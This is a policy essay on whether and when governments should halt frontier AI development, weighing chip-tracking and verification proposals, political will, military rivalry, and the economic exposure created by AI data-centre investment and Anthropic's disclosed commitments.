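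## Two other views: prepare the means to halt now, or do not halt at all

People who disagree about when to halt can still agree to work out now how countries would check on one another. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he conceded that the political will for a halt is missing, but argued for building an "off-switch", the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop, so that governments have the option.

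Preparing now makes it less risky to delay a halt, because enforcement stays possible while political will grows. In the earlier illustration, governments ended up with a 40% chance of wanting a halt but only a 10% chance of being able to enforce one. If preparation had kept the chance of being able to enforce a halt at 50%, the chance of success would have been 20% instead of 4%. Delay is still risky, though, because companies continue to train stronger models while governments prepare, and one of those models could be the dangerous one.

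### Barnett's five proposals

Barnett makes five proposals and stresses that they do not amount to a halt.

Tracking chips starts with finding existing stockpiles, at home and abroad, and cracking down on smuggling. New chips would have to confirm their location to work. Barnett would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would keep the hardware in a few big sites. This would not make anyone less dependent on AI, because a hospital that rents computing power needs the service as much as one that owns the chips. Tracking may also miss the chips that militaries depend on, since governments may refuse to include their secret data centres.

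Governments would withhold chip-making equipment from countries unlikely to accept inspections later, to keep the chip supply chain concentrated. This would not reduce the money already committed to AI or the expectation of further progress. Both might grow, because existing chip makers would face less competition.

The third proposal, chip monitoring, would do the most to limit the damage from a halt. If inspectors can tell training from inference, they can stop training and leave the hospital's note-taking software running. The monitoring devices would have to withstand attacks by a state, and so far they are mostly prototypes. Even perfect monitoring would not protect investors who had paid for future growth.

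Governments also need to know when to stop. Barnett proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps placing resident inspectors inside companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. Today's tests do not measure well how dangerous a model is, so it is hard to set clear red lines. Tracking capabilities does not affect any of the four kinds of dependence, unless it makes investors take the possibility of a halt more seriously.

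The last proposal is diplomacy, above all between the United States and China, which might start by exchanging information about where their large data centres are. Diplomacy could reduce the military loss from a halt, since rivals would stop together, but users and investors would be just as exposed to the economic losses.

Under all five proposals, investors could keep committing money in the expectation of better models. A government might preserve its ability to enforce a halt, yet find years later that halting had become far more expensive.

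### Whether the means would last without political support

Preparing for a halt also takes some political will. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In November 2026 negotiators were still discussing it as part of the annual defence bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said the company had privately told him it could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, notes that inspections are only one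 of several permitted methods, and that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move their chips.

The bill is meant to keep American chips out of China, so it can attract people with no interest in a halt. Barnett expects this kind of overlap because slowing or steering AI takes largely the same equipment as stopping it. But the bill's purpose also limits its use for a halt. It covers chips sent abroad, while most AI chips are in American data centres, and a tool for denying chips to China is an awkward basis for mutual inspections with China.

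Measures that depend on one president are easier to undo. President Biden's reporting order, which President Trump revoked, was close to what Barnett wants. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *We're not ready* in 2023, guessed that a pause would do harm if it rested on an executive order that the next president was likely to overturn.

A further objection to international measures is that it is hard to get rival states to commit to them. In June 2026 Anthropic stated that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, quotes this line with some scepticism and notes that the company's revenue would continue during a pause. A summary from Fudan University describes a conditional pause in which leading labs in several countries would stop together and verify that the others had stopped. The Internet Governance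 Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replies that knowing what to build is easier than getting states to commit to it. Its researchers learned this when they promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks.

That is a good reason not to expect much from technology alone, but it doesn't make the technical work pointless. Leaders can change their minds within weeks of a disaster, but a monitor that two hostile states both trust could take years to develop. If engineers don't start until leaders want a halt, political support may fade before the monitor is ready.

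A determined government can halt AI models within its own country even without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears about their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that it used export-control law because no AI safety law existed. But the government knew who ran those models and where to find them. A secret training run in another country would be much harder to stop.

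### Whether preparing becomes a reason to postpone

Connor Leahy and Gabe, who campaign against the race to build superintelligence, complain about people who privately want AI progress to stop but call a halt infeasible and publicly advocate something milder. If enough people do this, politicians may never learn how much support a halt has.

A similar worry applies to responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance what would make it pause. Governments might treat them as sufficient and never pass anything stronger. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, answered in *We're not ready* that the industry's own rules will become the minimum where there is support for strict regulation, and that elsewhere even an agreement to pause under certain conditions is progress. He also thought supporters of these policies should say openly that they want more, and wrote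 that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him.

His answer is persuasive about people who already want strict rules, but less so about politicians looking for a way to avoid them. After AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is harder for politicians to use preparation as an excuse if it includes a date or a test result that forces a decision.

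### Checkpoints and the harms of restraint

Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". He considers political will the main bottleneck and thinks it could change dramatically as AI's power becomes harder to deny, evidence about particular dangers accumulates, and AI affects more people's lives directly. He borrows a comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. The comparison shows what governments can do once they are convinced, though the Allies were fighting enemies who had already attacked.

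Carlsmith doubts that a single long pause, after which the race resumes, is the best form of restraint. He prefers repeated checkpoints. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would submit a detailed argument that the step was safe, and a neutral regulator would approve or refuse it. The rules would stay in force at every new level of capability, and regulators could adjust them, for instance if unapproved projects were catching up. He also thinks governments are more likely to adopt a system that offers a way to continue development.

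This could work fairly well within one country, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building any. It is harder between rival countries, because an American company might have to show its most valuable methods to an international body that includes Chinese inspectors, or people secretly working for China. If those methods leaked, they would help any hidden Chinese project and shorten the time that restraint could safely last.

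That time is limited anyway. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining the pause for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful that it could do so for decades.

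Restraint could also do serious harm. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power, which could result if countries merged their AI work into one project, or if one country used military supremacy to force the others to stop. Policing research as well as chips might take a frightening amount of surveillance. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. A badly run pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or let progress build up and then arrive too suddenly for society to adapt.

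Delay does harm even when none of this happens, though Carlsmith's estimate of the harm is lower than Bostrom's. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, whereas Bostrom assumes 2.5%. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and that risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that. But someone who thinks the risk from AI is below 1% even without a delay would have little reason to wait long.

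### The case against halting at any date

Amodei's objection to a halt does not depend on its timing. In November he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". In September he had predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later.

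The first reason is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a weaker one to a verified agreement that also stops China. The dispute over such an agreement is mainly about whether it is possible and would hold. The case against halting depends mostly on the belief in safety, since a cure for cancer would not help people if an uncontrolled AI killed them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this belief instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

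Amodei's promise to stop also leaves the judgement to his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive offered a plan for regulating the industry. If Anthropic concluded that AI was unsafe and halted, its competitors would keep going. Amodei would then need the same means of stopping everyone that Barnett wants to build. Amodei's and Barnett's requests already overlap. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports the Chip Security Act and two other chip-control bills. Amodei also wants outside evaluators inside AI companies and safety talks with China.

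The Trump administration also wants to press ahead, but for partly different reasons. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, adding that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He believes that light regulation will greatly boost the economy, and he called the warnings "a hoax", Garekar reported. Sacks suspected Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that companies worried about their own models were free to slow down on their own. This position gives the government much less reason to prepare the means to halt than Amodei's does, because a government that considers the danger imaginary doesn't expect to need them.

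### When dependence is a benefit

For opponents of a halt, growing dependence is partly good news, because much of what people would lose without AI is the benefit it gives them. Suppose a clinic replaces typists who cost $100,000 a year with software that does the job equally well for $20,000. The clinic saves $80,000 a year, which it would lose if the software disappeared.

The loss from a halt can, however, exceed the benefit AI was providing. If the clinic had to spend another $50,000 on hiring and training new typists, it would lose $130,000 in the first year, but only $80,000 of that would be lost benefit. Competition can widen the gap, because two armies that adopt AI to keep up with each other come to depend on it without either becoming safer.

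Dependence can also be a poor measure of benefits that haven't arrived yet. If Amodei is right about medicine, someone who will fall ill in 2032 could lose more from a halt than any shareholder, but that person doesn't know it and isn't lobbying anyone.

Calling dependence an obstacle therefore assumes that a halt is the right goal. Diabetics' need for insulin is an obstacle to banning it, but nobody would describe it that way without a reason for the ban. Barnett thinks the dangers of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate losses from restraint, and on that view "obstacle" is the right word. For anyone still undecided, those losses matter both in judging whether a halt would be worthwhile and in predicting whether governments would go through with it. The clinic's gains from its present software are a strong reason to keep that software running, but a much weaker reason to train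 its successor.

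## What the disagreement turns on

Supporters of an early halt and supporters of a late one both expect stopping AI to become harder as the economy and the armed forces come to rely on it, and both expect stronger models to alarm more people. A simple model shows how they can still reach opposite conclusions. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the quantities involved.

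### A model of will and cost

The people able to order a halt will do so when their political will, meaning the largest loss they would accept, is at least as large as the loss they expect a halt to cause. Both amounts rise as AI becomes more capable, and an alarming incident temporarily raises the loss they would accept.

Suppose W/C is 0.5 today, W doubles every 18 months and C doubles every 12. After t months, with no incident, the ratio is

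W/C = 0.5 × 2^(t/18 − t/12)

After two years, W is about 2.5 times its starting value and C is four times its starting value, so the ratio W/C has fallen to about 0.32. An incident that triples W would then raise the ratio to about 0.95, just short of a halt. The same incident today would raise it to 1.5.

Suppose that C doubles only every 24 months and nothing else changes. After two years the ratio is 0.63, and the incident raises it to about 1.9. Even without the incident, W would equal C after six years. In the fast-cost case, W would never reach C without an incident, because the ratio halves every three years.

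Someone who believes the first set of numbers should want a halt soon, while someone who believes the second can wait, even though they disagree only about how fast C grows. Two people who agree on both growth rates could still disagree about incidents. If C grows at the faster rate, an incident that triples W stops being enough for a halt after about 21 months, and one that quadruples W stops being enough after three years. Someone who accepts those growth rates could still reasonably wait if they expect incidents to become more alarming at least that quickly.

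For the same reason, the model has no single point of no return. A commenter on the forum post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* compared looking for one to asking when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball, which depends on how strong a net is available.

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) presents a related model of how governments respond to problems. In each period, a simulated government receives a random signal of trouble. If the signal plus any pressure left over from earlier periods exceeds a threshold, the government responds in full. Otherwise it responds partly or not at all, and the unanswered part carries over, though later good news can cancel it. Over a million simulated periods, policy barely changed in most periods and occasionally changed sharply. American federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 followed a similar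 pattern, with even more extremes.

If pressure accumulates in this way, an incident that brings W/C to 0.95 still matters, because a smaller one soon afterwards could be enough to trigger a halt. But the threshold in the simulation is fixed, while C keeps rising. Budget changes are usually much smaller than the losses from a halt. The budget data are therefore decent evidence that governments act late and in bursts, but weak evidence that they would act on the scale of a halt.

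### What the model leaves out

C is a total, but it matters politically who bears it. A halt that costs one company $10 billion has the same C as a halt that costs 100 million people $100 each. The company would hire lobbyists, while few of the 100 million would write a letter. Jones and Baumgartner add that opponents often don't resist small changes but mobilise against large ones, which helps to explain why chip tracking might pass where a halt would fail. They also note that when pressure for a change is strong enough, some of its opponents start to support the change.

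Leaders also act on the harm they think a pause would do, which may differ greatly from the harm it would actually do. Jones and Baumgartner argue that decision-makers tend to fix on one indicator and neglect the rest. A finance minister who watches share prices might greatly overestimate the harm of a training-only pause, because shares would fall within minutes while hospitals carried on as usual. Companies can also make a pause seem more harmful by promising benefits that, as Barnett points out, may not have materialised. Perceptions of danger can shift abruptly too. American officials had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse became public.

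The disagreement also depends on how long a halt takes to arrange. In the slow-cost case, if the extra will created by the incident halves every six months, W stays above C for about ten months. If it halves every three months, W stays above C for only about five. In the fast-cost case, an incident after one year raises the ratio of W to C to about 1.2, but the ratio drops below 1 again within two months, even if the extra will halves only every six months. A president could order domestic labs to stop within two months, but a treaty that took two years to negotiate would come too late in all three scenarios. Preparation would help by shortening the negotiations. Once a halt is law, its opponents need enough will to repeal it, so W may not have to stay high for as long as the halt lasts.

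W and C can also affect each other. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban might stockpile chips, so growing support for a halt could make one harder to enforce. A serious cyberattack might raise W by frightening people about AI, or raise C by convincing generals that they need stronger AI for defence. The effect would depend largely on whether people blamed the model, the criminals using it or a foreign government.

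Finally, C depends on the design of the halt. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, for instance, would still allow today's safe applications. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured. Reversibility should reassure investors, though perhaps not much if the halt is likely to be long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that learning enough to resume safely could take decades.

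A design that spares more services can matter as much as slower growth in dependence. If engineers in the fast-cost case find a way to spare enough services to halve C by the end of the second year, the ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.63. The incident then raises it to about 1.9, the same as in the slow-cost case.

If a government responds to an incident by calming the public with a measure that is easier than a halt, political will for a halt may fade before it is strong enough to bring one about.

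The model concerns only what governments would do. People who think a halt would be a mistake can accept all its arithmetic and be glad that the ratio is below 1.

### Five points at issue

The model and its omissions suggest five points on which evidence could change a reasonable person's mind about timing.

| Point at issue | Finding that would favour an early halt | Finding that would favour waiting |
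|---|---|---|
| How fast economic exposure grows | Expected losses from a halt rise faster than the will to bear them | Losses level off, or good substitutes appear |
| Whether a halt can spare services | Stopping training would increasingly mean shutting down AI in daily use | Inspectors can stop training and leave existing models running |
| Whether military reliance admits agreement | Armies resist limits more as they adopt more AI | Rivals accept verified limits despite relying on AI |
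| Whether industry power outgrows its opponents | Companies increasingly defeat measures that voters support | Opponents win more often as the industry grows |
| Whether alarm turns into lasting restraint | Governments drop or weaken rules once attention fades | Incidents leave behind binding rules that last |

Total spending on AI can overstate the economic exposure to a halt, because it includes data centres that would keep operating under a training-only pause. Even if exposure is growing fast, waiting could still be sensible if W grew faster. A stock-market crash might lower C, because some of the money investors would have lost in a halt would already be gone. But a government with a weak economy might be less willing to risk further damage.

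If a halt can leave existing AI services running, it would be less disruptive at any date, which helps both those who want one now and those who would wait. It would most help people who want to prepare, because work on chip monitoring could then lower C before a crisis. It would do little to persuade those who object mainly that a halt would delay cures for diseases, since a training-only pause would delay them too. If services can't be kept running, C rises with every hospital and office that adopts AI, and the case for waiting becomes much weaker.

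A country's best choice in a military race can depend on what its rival does, as Carlsmith shows in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Rivalry would look hopeless if each side were better off racing regardless. Carlsmith imagines a country that puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival races, this country should probably race too. If the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so holding back may be better even without enforcement.

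Whether a country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone depends on what it wants and how dangerous it believes a race to be. Suppose it values extinction at 0 and survival in a world it leads at 100. If racing alone carries a 50% risk of extinction and mutual restraint carries a 10% risk, racing is worth 50 on average, and restraint is worth 90% of the value the country puts on a world where power is shared. The country would then prefer restraint if it valued that world at more than about 56. A leader who thought the risks were 5% and 1% would have to value it at more than about 96. One president could therefore accept an agreement that the next would reject.

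Evidence about what leaders believe is at least as useful as evidence about how many weapons use AI. If rival governments come to see the danger the same way as AI improves, a late agreement may be easier to reach than an early one, even though their militaries would rely more on AI. If they never do, or if neither can verify what the other is doing, waiting won't help, but an early international halt would have failed for the same reason. That would strengthen the case for deterrence through sabotage, the alternative Hendrycks and colleagues propose, or for not attempting a halt.

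The industry's lobbying budget is a poor guide to its power, because companies may spend more when they are losing. A better measure is who wins when companies and voters want different things, and whether that changes as the industry grows. Barnett expects the people who run AI companies to remain hard to persuade, because companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. If so, support for a halt would have to come mostly from voters, unions, officials or businesses outside the industry.

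Alarm is the hardest of the five to judge in advance. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* called a pause or slowdown "pretty likely" after a string of incidents, above all a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But that describes a change of mood among people who follow AI closely, and officials may react differently. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's study of parliamentary questions and news coverage in Belgium in the 1990s, *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, found that sudden shifts of attention came partly from pressure building up behind barriers to change and partly from people copying one another. Copying could make the jump in W much larger than the incident alone would justify, but attention gained this way may fade as quickly.

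Failed attempts could even lower W. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht) warns that a campaign for a pause will probably fail and leave the politics of AI much worse than before. Testing that claim requires checking whether governments kept their new rules after news coverage faded, and whether campaigners who lost found the next attempt easier or harder.

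## Investment, revenue and economic growth

American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Money already spent is a sunk cost, gone whether or not there is a halt, so it should not affect the decision. Even so, a common argument against a halt is that no government would let so much money go to waste.

As Pierson warned, old investments can continue to earn money, and how much the chips and buildings earn depends on what governments allow. A halt would therefore cause future losses for lenders who expect repayment, suppliers with contracts that run for years, shareholders who have counted on growth, and builders whose jobs depend on the next site. The people facing these losses can vote and hire lobbyists to try to prevent them.

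Some of these losses mostly move money from one party to another. If a company defaults on $1 billion, its lender loses $1 billion, but the company keeps $1 billion it would otherwise have paid. An economist adding up society's losses would therefore leave that billion out, though a politician with the lender in their district would still count it.

### One data centre

Suppose a hypothetical company spends $10 billion on a data centre and borrows $6 billion of that from lenders, who get their money back before shareholders do. If models keep improving, the company expects the site's earnings after running costs to have a present value of $13 billion. If the site can only run existing models, it is worth $5 billion. If it has to close, the land, power connection and second-hand equipment sell for $1 billion.

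| | Models keep improving | Training-only pause | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the data centre | $13 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Lenders' share | $6 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Shareholders' share | $7 billion | nothing | nothing |

A training-only pause costs $8 billion, of which shareholders lose $7 billion and lenders $1 billion. A full shutdown costs $12 billion, of which lenders lose $5 billion. Neither total includes the construction bill. Debt affects how the loss is divided but not its size. If the company had borrowed only $4 billion, its lenders would have lost nothing in a training-only pause. The division matters because a government may worry much more about a failing bank or insurer than about shareholders who knew they were taking a risk.

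Waiting can also make a halt more expensive. In the example, if the pause comes before construction starts, the company keeps its $10 billion and loses only the $3 billion profit it hoped for. If the pause comes on opening day, it loses $8 billion. If the pause comes during construction, the company should finish the site only if it will be worth more than the remaining cost. With $4 billion spent and $6 billion to go, the company should abandon a site that will be worth only $5 billion, and the builders lose their jobs. With $8 billion spent and $2 billion to go, it should finish the site.

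Investors who see a pause coming will build less. If p is the chance of a training-only pause on opening day, the site is worth building only if

(1 − p) × 13 + p × 5 > 10

which is true when p is below 37.5%. A government that wants to keep the option of a halt could therefore limit the eventual losses by warning investors early that it might use it. The warning would have to be believable, and at present few investors seem to be planning for a halt.

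### The scale in late 2026

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that American spending on data centres and the computing and communications equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. About half of that is above the 2015 to 2022 trend.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) that analysts expect the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to invest about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. That is about $1 trillion a year at the economy's present size. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2% of GDP and the housing boom at 6.6%.

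In Slok's figures, data-centre spending rises from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to a forecast 3.1% in 2027, doubling about every 20 months. In the earlier model of will and cost, the expected loss from a halt doubled every 12 months in one case and every 24 in the other, so spending growth is closer to the slower case. Analysts expect spending to level off as a share of GDP after 2027. But spending is only a rough guide to the loss from a halt, because each further year at 3% of GDP adds new data centres to those already standing, minus any that wear out. Kotlikoff (2026) says in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* that AI is on track to make up more than half of American net investment (what remains after replacing worn-out assets) by 2028 and two thirds by 2030.

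The big AI companies have also come to rely more on borrowing. They used to pay for nearly all of this investment out of their own profits, so a slump would have hurt mainly their shareholders. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, dates the change to late 2025, when the companies' capital spending overtook their operating cash flow and they raised over $100 billion of new debt. They also signed lease commitments worth hundreds of billions that will not show on their balance sheets for years. In a June presentation, Slok (2026) showed that AI accounted for between 38% and 87% of the new money raised this year in each of the markets for investment-grade bonds, high-yield bonds and venture capital.

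Some of these arrangements make it hard to tell who would lose money in a halt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which is guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom. If a halt stopped the lease payments, much of the loss could fall on Broadcom's shareholders, who may not think of themselves as lenders to an AI lab.

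Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, made the company's accounts public on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter results. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to the price of computing power rented at short notice, and also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

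The largest number in the prospectus is the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. Much of this is not due for years, and some may never be paid. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within a year of 30 September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread out to 2045. About $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or can be terminated. But Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity, with some exceptions.

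A contract's exit terms matter more than its total price. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments from December 2026 onward would total $37.5 billion, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion.

Less is public about OpenAI. Your AI Reference puts its value at $852 billion in March, when it raised $122 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to sell shares to the public next year. Once it does, many more people will own shares that would lose value if frontier AI were halted.

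### How much depends on better models

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) found that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If Anthropic alone stopped releasing new models, it might lose most of its revenue, because its customers would move to rivals with newer ones. But if every developer stopped, there would be no newer model to switch to, and customers would probably keep paying for the newest one available.

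Customers might pay less, though. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million, Nolan reported. In a long pause, the leaders would stop advancing and weaker competitors could catch up, which would lower prices further, to the benefit of customers and at the expense of investors.

Anthropic's existing business looks fairly healthy. Sacra calculates that its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending covers more than serving customers, so a pause limited to training would remove some of it.

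Anthropic has clearly planned for a much bigger business than the one it has. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the company would take in about $290 billion by the end of 2030, nearly $160 billion less than the commitments due by then. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, but it also has staff to pay. The shortfall could be smaller, because some contracts would lapse and revenue could still grow as more firms adopted existing models. Investors were also counting on growth when they valued the company at $965 billion in May, which is about 14 times its annual revenue even at the third-quarter rate.

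Nobody outside the company can say how much of that expected growth requires better models, but Anthropic seems to think a great deal of it does. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A halt would forbid this for both Anthropic and its rivals, which would remove part of the reason for the plan.

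A short delay is much less threatening. According to Radar Digital, when Anthropic filed to sell shares, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, but it still continued with the sale. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that a brief pause might leave investors almost unharmed if they believed it would end, but it isn't evidence of how a halt of several years would affect them.

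### AI's share of American growth

Estimates of AI's share of American economic growth range from about a third to about two thirds, mainly because of imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $100 chip from abroad, statisticians add $100 of investment and subtract $100 of imports, leaving GDP unchanged.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates AI's contribution to GDP growth by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports their result for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth, or 35%. Without the 0.45-point deduction for imports, the contribution would have been 1.18 points, or 56%.

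Apollo's estimate does not deduct imports. In a November entry in *The Daily Spark*, Slok (2026) calculates that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% growth over the last three quarters, or about 65%, and says that accounting for imports would lower the figure. Most of the gap between 35% and 65% therefore disappears once both estimates treat imports the same way. The rest could easily come from the different periods they cover.

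Neither method is wrong, but only the net figure measures how much AI investment contributed to growth in the United States. The net figure is also unstable. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment contributed 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and only 0.14 after. Soto and colleagues warn that the national accounts have no line for AI, so the categories used instead include ordinary office computers and power lines that serve no data centre. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) points out that the calculation is mechanical and leaves out spending prompted by rising share prices.

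Other analysts include this wealth effect. In February, *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reported an estimate that AI investment and the wealth effect together drove one third of growth. This estimate is close to the Fed economists' figure but measures something different.

These calculations don't account for the fact that, without the boom, some of the workers, loans and electricity would have gone to other uses. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's net effect, assuming that 75% of the extra data-centre spending went on imports. In the model, the buildout had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The rise in AI shares brought the total to about 0.6%. Together, the buildout and the rise in shares lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or some 500,000 people.

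| Estimate | Period | Imports deducted | Wealth effect included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | No | 0.73 of 2.1 points of growth |
| The same, before imports | First quarter of 2026 | No | No | 1.18 of 2.1 points of growth |
| Slok | Three quarters to November 2026 | No | No | 1.3 of about 2 points of growth |
| Furman, buildout only | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Yes | No | GDP 0.3% higher |
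| Furman, with share gains | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Yes | Yes | GDP 0.6% higher |

The headline growth figures for the third quarter are hard to interpret. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, and spending on information-processing equipment at 37.4%. But trade took 3.3 percentage points off growth, partly because so much of the equipment was imported, while companies building up inventories added 1.6 points. Goldman Sachs economists thought the economy was already passing "the peak impulse from the AI boom". That can be true even while spending stays enormous, because growth depends on how much investment rises. If AI investment held steady at 3% of GDP, it would contribute very little to growth, although a sudden stop would still hurt the economy.

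### Whether the size of the boom is an obstacle

Furman's model works much the same way in reverse. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. That slowdown would be unwelcome but not a recession. A training-only pause should do less damage, since some data centres would keep earning revenue and replacing worn-out chips.

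Slok is more worried. He blames the severity of the 2008 recession on the fall in housing investment from 6.2% to 3.0% of GDP in under three years, and he warns that AI investment could fall about as fast as it has risen. The comparison probably overstates the danger to the United States, which imports most of its AI equipment but builds its own houses. Still, Furman's result comes from one model, in which people form expectations from past patterns. No government is known to have ordered its most valuable industry to stop developing its main product, and if several large lenders failed at once, the damage could spread in ways that past patterns would not predict.

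Most people would notice the loss through share prices. Bivens calculates in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that if American shares fell from about 40 times company earnings to 30, households would be $10 trillion poorer on paper. Households tend to cut their spending by about 2% of such a loss, which comes to $200 billion, or roughly 0.65% of GDP. The effect on the economy would therefore be moderate, even though the loss is twelve times a year's data-centre spending. Politicians could still react strongly, since anyone with a retirement account would see the fall within days.

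Much of the harm from a halt would fall outside the United States. If three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, foreign suppliers would lose most of the orders. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the memory that AI chips need large amounts of. Axios reported that AI products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. A halt would therefore be easier for Washington than it appears from the raw spending figures, but some of the countries whose cooperation is needed for a treaty would have a strong reason to object.

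Other people would gain from a halt. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of factories fell by 22% and of offices and warehouses by 13% each. The AI boom is probably responsible for some of this. It adds demand to an economy already near full employment, so the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher, which hurts anyone who needs a loan to build. Investment in data centres barely responds to interest rates because their owners expect such high returns. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres crowded out home building (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

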